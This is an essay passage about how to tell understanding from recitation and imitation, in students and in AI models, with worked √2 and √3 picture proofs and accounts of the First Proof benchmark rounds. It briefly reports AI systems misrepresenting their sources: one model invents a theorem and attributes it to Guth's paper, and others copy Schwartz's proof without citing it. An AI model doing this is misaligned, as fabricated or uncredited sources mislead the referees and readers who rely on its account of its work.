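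Many students, including some taking geometry, rotated the page to decide whether a tilted figure was a square. When the interviewer rotated the page back, they often said the figure was now a diamond. Perception may partly explain this, because a square standing on a corner looks like a different shape even to adults, as Ernst Mach pointed out in the 19th century.

Several students said that a parallelogram has parallel opposite sides and agreed that a particular figure had them, but still denied that it was a parallelogram because it didn't look like one. Misperception can't explain this mistake, since they had seen that the sides were parallel. They could recite a correct definition but didn't use it to classify the figure.

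Schoenfeld found something similar among college students who could write proofs. He asked them first to prove a result about a circle and then to construct such a circle. The proof established all the properties they needed for the construction, but nearly a third began it with guesses that contradicted what they had just proved.

This can happen with a pair of problems like his. Suppose a circle touches two lines that meet at V, and touches one of them at P. A student proves that the centre lies on the bisector of the angle at V. The student then gets the two lines and the point P, and has to draw the circle. The radius at P is perpendicular to the line through P, so the centre is where that perpendicular crosses the bisector. But the student guesses that the centre is halfway along the perpendicular between the two lines, which looks plausible but is wrong because that point is not on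 the bisector.

Schoenfeld thinks such students saw little connection between proof and discovery. Their courses may have encouraged this view, since the New York examination he describes gave full marks for an accurate construction with no explanation. Some of them may not have noticed that the first problem was relevant, in which case a hint would have helped. Either way, their proofs were poor evidence that they could use the results.

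He also cites a much larger survey, in which American 13-year-olds had to say how many buses an army needs for 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. Of those who worked the problem, 70% did the division correctly, but only 23% gave the right answer, 32. Another 29% answered "31 remainder 12". If they had been imagining the buses, they would have noticed that twelve soldiers had no seat.

### The square root of 2 as a picture

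In the early 1950s, the mathematician Stanley Tennenbaum found a spatial version of the proof that √2 is irrational. Miller and Montague (2009) present it as follows in *Irrationality From The Book*.

1. Suppose a² = 2b² for some positive whole numbers, and take the smallest such pair. Draw a square with side a. Its area equals that of two squares with side b.
2. Put the two smaller squares inside the big one, in opposite corners. They overlap in the middle and leave the other two corners bare.
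3. The two squares together have exactly enough area to cover the big one. So whatever they waste by overlapping must equal what they leave bare.
4. Along one side of the big square, a small square covers b and leaves a − b. The bare corners are therefore squares with side a − b, and the overlap is a square with side b − (a − b) = 2b − a.
5. So (2b − a)² = 2(a − b)². These are smaller positive whole numbers with the same property, which contradicts step 1.

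*Grationality, With a Spoon* (2025) retells this with carpets. If two carpets have the same total area as the floor of a room, the area left bare must equal the area covered twice.

A student who understands the picture can also say what happens with numbers that only nearly work. Take a = 7 and b = 5 and draw the squares on squared paper. The big square has 49 cells and the two small ones have 50 in total. The overlap is 3 by 3, or 9 cells, and the two bare corners are 2 by 2, or 8 cells together. The carpets have one cell too many, and so does the overlap. In general, whenever b is less than a and a is less than 2b:

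overlap − bare area = 2b² − a²

The same step can be repeated with the overlap as the new big square and the bare corners as the new small ones. Starting from the fraction 99/70, it gives:

| a | b | a² | 2b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 70 | 9,801 | 9,800 |
| 41 | 29 | 1,681 | 1,682 |
| 17 | 12 | 289 | 288 |
| 7 | 5 | 49 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two areas always differ by 1. If a fraction were exactly equal to √2, the two areas would be equal in every row, and the rows would have to go on for ever with smaller and smaller whole numbers.

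The picture also shows why the argument fails for √4. If a² = 4b², then a = 2b, and four small squares cover the big one exactly, with no overlaps or gaps. The picture therefore gives no smaller solution, and there is no contradiction. An examiner can ask a student to draw this and explain why the argument stops.

### From squares to triangles

A good imitator who has learned Tennenbaum's picture will probably try to prove that √3 is irrational by putting three squares in three corners of a big one. This fails because neighbouring squares overlap in long rectangles and part of the middle is covered three times, so no smaller copy of the original arrangement appears.

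Miller and Montague use equilateral triangles instead. The area of an equilateral triangle is a fixed multiple of the square of its side, so if a² = 3b², a triangle with side a has the same area as three triangles with side b. Put the three in the corners of the big one. Each pair overlaps in a small triangle at the middle of a side. Two lengths b share a side of length a there, so each overlap has side 2b − a. An upside-down triangle stays bare in the centre. Its side is what remains of b after an overlap at each end:

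b − 2(2b − a) = 2a − 3b

The three overlaps together must equal the bare triangle, so 3(2b − a)² = (2a − 3b)², which is a smaller solution.

Students can check this on triangular grid paper with a = 7 and b = 4. The big triangle contains 49 small cells, and the other three contain 16 each, or 48 in total. Each overlap is a single cell. The bare triangle has side 2, so it contains 4 cells, one more than the three overlaps combined.

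Asking for the √3 version without mentioning triangles tests whether a student knows why the √2 proof uses squares. The proof needs a shape whose smaller copies fit into its corners and leave overlaps and gaps of that same shape. The question is hard, so failing it is weak evidence that a student doesn't understand the √2 picture. Many more students who understand the picture should succeed if the examiner supplies the triangles and asks only for the lengths.

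The geometric method works for only a few square roots. Miller and Montague use pentagons and extra steps for √5, and more triangles for √6 and √10. *A geometric proof that √3, √5 and √7 are irrational* (Podestá, 2020) adapts the picture to those three numbers and proves that its version of the method can't be extended further. But the proof by counting prime factors works for every whole number that isn't a square. So a student who finds the picture clearer may still need the prime-factor proof to understand which square roots are irrational.

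### Why a picture might reveal understanding

The usual proof relies on even numbers, which Tennenbaum's proof doesn't use. A student who has memorised only the words of the usual proof won't have an explanation ready for the overlaps, but one who understands why the fraction has to be in lowest terms can recognise the same idea in the choice of the smallest squares. A drawing also lets students check their own work, because they can see without a teacher's help that something is wrong if the cells don't add up.

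But students can memorise pictures too. Tennenbaum's picture is well known, and Podestá mentions a website with more than thirty proofs that √2 is irrational. A student could easily learn to draw the squares and say that the overlap equals the gaps. Asking about 7 and 5, or about √4, is a better test because the student has to use the picture.

A picture can also convince people of a claim without proving it. When Shaughnessy and Burger asked whether a four-sided figure with parallel opposite sides must also have equal opposite sides, most students tried to draw one that didn't. After several failures, they concluded that it must, because "I can't draw them any other way". They were right, but a few failed drawings don't prove it. An examiner should therefore ask why the picture would look the same for every a and b.

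However, a picture may let students show understanding that the usual proof hides. *Marching in squares* (2015) says that beginners almost always struggle with proof by contradiction, and presents Tennenbaum's argument so that readers notice the contradiction only at the end. A student who can explain why the overlap has the same area as the gaps combined, but gets lost when asked to suppose something false, has understood much of the mathematics.

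The direct evidence for spatial questions consists mainly of classroom episodes and interviews. These show that some people can recite an argument and fail such a question, but not how often people who understand the argument fail it. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires that rate as well as the failure rate among people who can only recite the argument.

### People who think without pictures

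Some people who understand geometry may do badly on these questions because they have little visual imagery. In 1945 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard published *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, based partly on asking mathematicians how they thought. Most reported vague images, but George Birkhoff visualised algebraic symbols and George Pólya relied on words.

Hadamard's own images hardly resembled the objects. When he went through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, he saw the known primes as a confused mass and their product as a point some way off. Adding 1 gave a second point just beyond the first. These images helped him keep track of the whole argument, though they didn't contain the reasoning. Henri Poincaré contrasted the logical Hermite with Joseph Bertrand, who traced figures in the air while he talked. If an examiner asked all these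 people to describe what they saw, equally good mathematicians would give very different answers.

People with aphantasia have little or no voluntary visual imagery. In 2010 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described MX, a man who had lost the ability to form mental pictures but still performed normally on tasks that seem to require them. Blind people can also think spatially. Bernard Morin, who went blind as a child, worked on how to turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, and made clay models of the stages.

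So an examiner should test what a person can work out about the objects and let them choose the method. A blind student could handle cardboard squares. Someone who prefers numbers could place one square from 0 to b and the other from a − b to a, and find that they overlap from a − b to b, a length of 2b − a.

A failure is also more informative when students can draw instead of doing everything in their heads, just as an anxious student's failure is more informative when the test is in a quiet room.

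### Spatial ability and mathematical achievement

Psychologists measure spatial ability with tasks such as rotating a shape mentally or imagining a folded piece of paper. *Why do spatial abilities predict mathematical performance?* cites a correlation of about 0.5 between spatial and mathematical ability, and one of 0.32 in a small study of twins aged 6 to 12. It also describes a study in which spatial ability still predicted mathematics scores after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, processing speed and working memory.

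With a correlation of 0.5, about a third of people who are below average in spatial ability are above average in mathematics, if both scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. With a correlation of 0.32, it is about 40%. A low score on a mental rotation test is therefore weak evidence that a particular student doesn't understand a proof.

Training studies could show whether improving spatial ability also improves mathematics. Spatial skills do improve with practice. *First demonstration of effective spatial training for near transfer to spatial performance* cites a meta-analysis of 217 studies in which training had an average effect of 0.47 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than about 68% of untrained people. For children under 13, the effect was 0.61.

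The benefits for mathematics are less consistent. According to *Spatial Visualization Supports Students' Math*, the first published experiment found that 40 minutes of mental rotation helped children aged 6 to 8 with problems such as 4 + __ = 7. In a later attempt to repeat and extend it, children who trained for six weeks got better at rotating flat shapes but not at mathematics. *Supporting senior high-school students' measurement and geometry performance* finds the most promising results in longer programmes that train many spatial skills alongside ordinary mathematics lessons. These programmes make it hard to separate the effect of better spatial ability from that of learning to connect pictures with the mathematics. Connecting pictures with the mathematics is closer to what a question about Tennenbaum's squares tests.

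### Sight and concept in AI models

An AI model can fail a question about a diagram because it misreads the image or because it doesn't understand what the diagram represents. An examiner can tell these apart by giving the model the same figure as an image and as coordinates. For a = 7 and b = 5, the big square runs from (0, 0) to (7, 7), one small square from (0, 0) to (5, 5) and the other from (2, 2) to (7, 7). The examiner asks for the areas of the overlap and the bare corners, and what these areas imply about 49 and 50.

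If a model succeeds with coordinates but fails with the image, it probably misread the image. The examiner can check by asking how many squares the image contains and where they meet. If the model fails with both but can do the arithmetic when asked separately, it probably hasn't grasped how the areas are related. If it succeeds only with the image, it may have recognised a famous diagram and recited the explanation that goes with it. A model given coordinates can calculate where two squares overlap just by comparing numbers, so it should also have to explain why the overlap and the uncovered area are equal when a² = 2b².

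*Forgotten Polygons* (2025), by Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, shows how much a model's performance in geometry can depend on its vision. The best models they tested correctly identified fewer than half of a set of regular polygons. GPT-4o counted the sides of irregular polygons correctly only 7% of the time, but this rose to 93% when the researchers labelled the diagrams and prompted it to refer to the labels. GPT-4o could evidently count, so it originally failed largely because it didn't pick out the sides in the image. But it may have counted the labels without connecting them to sides, so the higher score doesn't show that it had a sound concept of a polygon.

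Researchers usually give models the ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, so a failure is less likely to come from misreading an image. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

Scores on the next version rose even faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover what the moves do and what the goal is. When it appeared in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).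 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

By November it was clear that language models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar spatial world, although the March scores could be read as evidence that they can't. Astra's 70.3% shouldn't be taken as the limit of its ability, because the same model scored 100% with an adapted setup. How much credit the model deserves for the 100% depends on what that setup supplied. If it only helped the model keep track of earlier moves, it was like giving a student paper. If it included hints about how such games work, some of the understanding came from the people who designed the setup.

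## Unpublished problems and new theorems

The first person to prove that √2 is irrational had no earlier proof to recite, so the proof is strong evidence that this person understood it. The same proof from a student today is weak evidence of understanding, because the student has many other people's proofs to copy. An examiner can put a student or a machine in nearly the first prover's position by setting a problem whose solution nobody has published.

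A useful unpublished problem needs an idea that the solver can't look up, so changing the numbers in an old problem isn't enough. Probably nobody has published a proof that √20,262,026 is irrational. But half of that number is odd, so the usual proof for √2 works with almost no change, and a good imitator could write it.

### Encrypted answers

Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer, started a project called First Proof to test AI systems on unpublished problems. In February 2026, they published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), in fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas, minor theorems used to prove a bigger one. The group had proved each one in about five pages or less, and had never put the proofs online or presented them in a talk. They posted the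 answers in encrypted form and made them readable on 13 February, about a week after the questions. The rules let AI systems search the web freely but barred human help with the mathematics.

These precautions didn't fully prevent contamination. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems in the team's own trials, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. For another problem, an archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of a proof, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps, so contamination evidently doesn't guarantee success.

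OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved more problems than the team did in its trials. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Together, the two companies solved as many as eight problems, at least in part. People using public models solved only one problem beyond the two solved in the team's trials.

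The companies may have had better unreleased models, but nobody could rule out human help. OpenAI said its models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, while Google said no human had intervened. So this round made recitation unlikely but left it unclear whether the systems had produced their proofs unaided. The organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

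### Expert grading

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), other mathematicians contributed ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system except through a service that kept no data. They also wrote down in advance what was new in their proofs and how hard they thought each problem was.

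The organisers tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and an AI search found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly. None of these models solved any of the ten remaining problems.

The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and checks its work. Each system had 24 hours and no human input. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions were minor if a referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix any error and would not need to check the correction.

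Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. The best system, ProofCouncil, built by researchers at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, produced passing solutions to six. It gave no answer to a seventh problem because of server errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, solved that problem on its own, so ProofCouncil would probably have solved it too. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone produced passing solutions to five problems for $117, while ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186.

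### A problem about weights

One of the June problems can be stated without advanced mathematics. Some nonnegative weights add up to 1, and each is kept with probability p, independently of the others. For which values of p is the total weight kept at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

Two examples rule out most of the larger values.

- Suppose p is between 1/2 and 1, and there are two weights of 1/2. To reach p you have to keep both, which happens with probability p². This is less than p.
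- Suppose p is between 1/3 and 1/2, and there are three weights of 1/3. You have to keep at least two, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.4 this is only 0.352.

The hard case is when p is below 1/3. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, proved that the inequality holds whenever p is at most 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main new idea was a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many small groups of numbers from a list must have a non-negative sum if the whole list does.

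ProofCouncil used a different approach to prove the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for every fraction 2/k with k at least 6, such as 2/7 and 2/9. The referees thought the 2/k result was new. ProofCouncil's main tool was a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture in slightly different form, but ProofCouncil didn't identify it as one. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to cover the very small values of p as well.

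Relating an argument to other mathematics is one of the abilities on Avigad's list, so ProofCouncil's understanding had a gap here. But the contributors regarded this connection as their main discovery, and a good mathematician could easily miss it. ProofCouncil did better on a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. The proof took a different approach from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result.

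### What the graders found wrong

The referees often complained that the systems spelled out routine steps in great detail and hurried over the difficult ones. On a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the claim that the model had to prove.

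A system built at Princeton tried to prove false statements on two problems, though technical faults had disrupted its run.

Some errors were hard to find because people wouldn't make them. After the February round, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Referees learn where to look for errors by reading human proofs, just as teachers choose exam questions with human misunderstandings in mind. A fluent machine-written proof can contain errors in places that a referee wouldn't normally check closely.

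The referees' comments on another problem matter most for the question of memory. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had proved the conjecture that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, the loop made by giving the strip a half-twist and joining its ends. For First Proof he changed the problem so that his published results no longer applied directly. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve it fairly quickly, and said that someone who didn't know the proof might work on it for years. He also said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

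Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. In places they copied his wording and even the labels on his diagrams. Two never cited his paper, and the third cited it only as background. Adapting the proof took real mathematical work, and ProofCouncil's solution included a construction that surprised the referees. Still, this is largely imitative proving at a very high level. When a problem is unpublished, a solver can't recite its solution but can still borrow from the solution to a similar problem.

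*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, another organiser. She thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in either subject or ideas, but she was not sure they were harder.

An example with invented figures shows why this distance matters. Suppose that half the solvers who lack understanding can only recite and the other half can imitate. On an unpublished problem close to the literature, the reciters fail, the imitators succeed with probability 0.4, and solvers who understand succeed with probability 0.6. Solvers who lack understanding then have an overall success rate of 0.2, so a correct proof has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3 in favor of understanding. On a problem far from the literature, the probability of success might be 0.02 for imitators and 0.3 for solvers who understand.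 The overall rate for solvers who lack understanding is then 0.01, and the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.01 = 30.

### The October round

The systems improved quickly. First Proof (2026) reports that in October, on ten new problems, ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. At least one system solved each problem. The graders now gave negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they could not solve a problem. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted nothing on five problems and solved three of the other five.

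Writing remained a weakness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's got negative average marks for exposition. ProofCouncil's proofs are also hard to attribute, because the system contains five models from three companies, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). As with human co-authors, one model may find an idea while another catches a mistake, so a good answer from the system doesn't show that any one model could have produced it.

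### Theorems that nobody had proved

In First Proof, a human has always solved the problem first. AI systems have since proved results that nobody had proved before. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. When you rotate an object in ordinary space, the axis stays in place. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must also keep some smaller part of that space within itself. The model constructed a transformation that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the model's five-page paper. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the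 proof.

OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in October, with results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42% of the problems. It withdrew three proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs.

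Recitation can't explain these results, because a model can recite only what its training data contained, and the data can't contain a proof that nobody had written. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the answer given recitation alone is therefore zero if no earlier proof existed, and close to zero if we are almost sure of that. Although fame makes the √2 proof a poor test, we can be surer that a famous open problem had no earlier proof than that an obscure one had none. Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and they would almost certainly have noticed a correct one.

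Blind search can't explain most of these results either, because it works only for short proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model used very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result, far too few to find a long proof by trying steps at random. So the model must have been very good at choosing what to try.

Search is a more plausible explanation for counterexamples, because one object found by luck can refute a general claim. But only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Even for these, the hard part may be knowing where to look or proving that the object works.

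### New to whom?

A proof that is new to an examiner may already have been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this a misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the announcement.

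Finding those papers was useful, since some were obscure and described the problem in different terms, but it was evidence of skill at searching and reading. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports a similar case, in which one of the start-up Axiom Math's proofs turned out to be a misdescribed search result.

Models have since produced original solutions to Erdős problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The 2025 episode is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now, but as it showed, someone still has to find out whether a result is new, and for minor problems this can be harder than checking the proof.

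In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens with ordinary conjectures. They chose 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each, having already used AI models twice to filter out conjectures that were no longer open. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, with web access. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried whatever was still left. These two models could not search the web but could read the earlier attempts.

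The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Each one was then checked by a fresh copy of the model that wrote it, and 84% passed, though a copy may miss the same mistakes as the original.

The researchers sorted the proofs into four groups: proofs of conjectures that later papers had already settled, immediate or straightforward consequences of known results, proofs that looked original to non-specialists, and unclear cases. Despite the filtering, nine fell into the first group, and in three of those the model also gave an independent argument. An examiner who learns that a result is old still has to compare the arguments, because an old theorem can have a new proof, as with Tennenbaum's carpets proof that √2 is irrational.

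Many of the counterexamples were less impressive. An AI reviewer classed about 60% of those from the first two attempts as off-the-shelf, meaning examples that a specialist would routinely try. Some exploited a careless statement. A mathematician who writes that every odd number below 9 has an irrational square root presumably forgot about 1, and pointing out that √1 = 1 refutes the sentence without addressing the idea behind it. In the study, one model used a network with a single point to refute a conjecture about networks. By the third attempt the easy cases were gone, and the reviewer judged that five of the six counterexamples required a non-obvious change to known ones.

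### Recombining known methods

Even an original proof usually consists of known parts. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," the mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a range from a model that reproduces a published solution to one that combines known results in a way that counts as proper research. It adds that it can be hard to tell where a given solution falls in this range.

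Human proofs cover much of the same range. The mathematicians who wrote one First Proof problem described their own solution as a translation of an argument about groups into the theory of von Neumann algebras, which concerns infinite-dimensional transformations. The hard part was making the argument work there. If recombining known ideas ruled out understanding, most mathematicians, including these, wouldn't understand their own theorems.

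The insight needed to combine the parts matters more. To adapt the proof that √2 is irrational to √20,262,026, a student only has to notice that 20,262,026 is twice an odd number. Someone who meets the Gaussian integers and then thinks of using a² − 2b² to explain why 99/70 is so close to √2 has also combined known ideas, but first had to recognise what two number systems have in common.

A solver can sometimes use long calculations where a person would use a clever idea. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, one system in the June round solved a problem by a method that the problem's contributors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Such a proof may be just as new, but we would learn less from it about how well the solver understood the problem.

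### Attempts, failures and the choice of problems

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that much of the public evidence comes from announced successes, while failures go unreported. The number of attempts, the amount of human help and the cost often go undisclosed too. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a list, and a company tries it on 100 of them. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An announcement of such a success would look the same as one about a system that solves most problems it tries.

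OpenAI said its model had tried about 4,000 problems, which means the model made some progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. But OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to judge how much guidance the model had on the others.

*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids these issues by fixing the whole setup in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty, and five models tried all of them with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Jenne and colleagues' models, however, proposed answers to 125 of 200 conjectures. We can learn little from a success rate unless we know how the researchers chose the problems. Many recent conjectures are ones that nobody has tried hard to settle, while Bloom picked problems that people had failed to solve for years.

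A low success rate on open problems isn't evidence that a system lacks understanding, since mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try. Which problems it solves can be more informative. Skilled imitation would explain its record well if it solved only problems that closely resembled published ones, but less well if it also solved some that didn't, even with a success rate of 6%.

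### Whether proving new theorems is understanding

There is a strong argument that proving a new theorem shows understanding. Someone who proves a new theorem can't recite the proof from memory, and can't find a long one by trying steps at random. They have to judge which ideas apply, notice when an approach is failing and combine the steps into a proof. People call this understanding when mathematicians do it, and nobody gives a mathematician who has proved a major theorem a comprehension test before accepting that they understand the subject. Defenders of this argument say a proof should also be enough for a machine, especially one that has proved results in most areas of mathematics.

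The other side can reply that a proof is enough to show understanding in a human because a person who proves a hard theorem can nearly always explain it and say where it would fail. We have much less experience with machines, which might prove a theorem without having these other abilities. Tao makes a related point about mathematics as a whole. Solving problems used to go together with developing techniques, training students and improving everyone's understanding, so it served as a convenient measure of all of them. Now problems may be solved without achieving the other goals. Tao expects that we may soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understands well enough to explain.

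Abouzaid and colleagues say that choosing questions and creating the concepts needed to answer them matter at least as much as proving a given statement. They cite Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new mathematics of how such objects change. *First Proof* tests only the last stage of such work, proving a given statement. Jenne and colleagues found that 340 of the 410 responses from their models introduced no new definition. But the task was to settle a stated conjecture, and many good human proofs don't need new definitions either.

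Outside mathematics, models with similar benchmark results can differ widely at real work. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models some of its own tasks, such as planning research projects, and judges the results by the standards it applies to staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better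 work by people.

These failures are evidence that a model can prove new theorems without being a good researcher in general. They are much weaker evidence about whether it understands mathematics, because Epoch studies trends in AI, and many excellent mathematicians would do badly at designing its charts or planning its projects. Some of the faults would matter in mathematics too, though. A solver that can't pick out the most important finding in a report may also have trouble identifying the important step in its own proof, as the First Proof referees' complaints suggest.

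The two sides disagree partly because one is asking about understanding a proof and the other about understanding its field. It is hard to believe that ProofCouncil found a new and flawless proof about the heat equation without any grasp of how the argument works, but it could plausibly lack much of what an expert knows about the field, including which questions are worth asking next.

An examiner can test the narrower claim by asking about the new proof, which no textbook explains. ProofCouncil's result about weights covers every fraction 2/k with k at least 6. It can't be extended to k = 5, because three equal weights then give a probability of only 0.352, which is less than 2/5. The examiner could ask which step of the proof fails when k is 5, and why.

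## Evidence from how the answer was produced

Suppose two students hand in the same correct proof that √3 is irrational. One worked out which properties of 2 the original proof needs and checked that 3 has them. The other changed the 2s in a remembered proof to 3s and happened to check both cases. Only the first student is likely to be able to prove that √12 is irrational, and an examiner who had watched them work could have predicted this. Watching the process matters even more with something like Block's lookup machine, which gives good answers to every question in an examination of fixed length. Researchers can now examine some of the calculations inside AI models and track people's eye movements as they read a proof.

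### A network that memorised and then calculated

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it suddenly got nearly all the others right too, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

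Nanda and colleagues studied the trained network's weights and worked out how it added. The seven-hour clock, on which 5 + 4 = 2, is a smaller example of the method.

1. Turn each number into an angle. On the seven-hour clock, 5 becomes 5/7 of a full turn and 4 becomes 4/7.
2. Combine the angles. Together they make 9/7 of a turn, which ends in the same place as 2/7. The network stores angles as sines and cosines, so it combines them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
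3. For each possible answer, turn back by that answer's angle and take the cosine of what remains. The right answer leaves no angle, and the cosine of zero is 1, the highest possible score.
4. Do the same at several speeds of rotation and add up the scores.

Step 4 is necessary because at a single speed, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The 113-hour network used five speeds. At one of them, each hour is 14/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 hours is off by 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full circle, and it scores 0.998. At another speed, each hour is 35/113 of a turn, so the same answer is off by nearly half a turn and scores −0.99.

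To check this account, the researchers erased parts of the network's output. Erasing any of the five speeds made the network much worse, while erasing everything else made it slightly better.

They then used the same erasures to find when the network stopped relying on memory. Erasing the five speeds should ruin answers calculated by rotation but not memorised ones. For the first 1,400 passes, the network got better at the training sums even with the five speeds erased, so it was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its normal performance on those sums stayed the same, but erasing the speeds did increasing damage, so the network was switching to rotation for sums it already got right. It still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. Training also penalised large weights, and between 9,400 and 14,000 passes this penalty removed most of what the network had memorised.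 Its performance on new sums jumped only then.

An examiner who tested the network on new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, although it had already learned most of the general method. But the method is narrow, because the network couldn't add on a clock with 112 hours without more training. It also couldn't explain anything.

Larger models also use rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating that helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations. The model also uses this mechanism to work out which month is six months after August.

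### Which training texts influence an answer

Another way to study the process is to identify which training texts made a model's answer more likely. Removing a text, retraining the model and comparing the results would test this directly, but it would take far too much computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead estimated how the probability of an answer would change if a text had counted slightly more in training. It covered 5 million texts and two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

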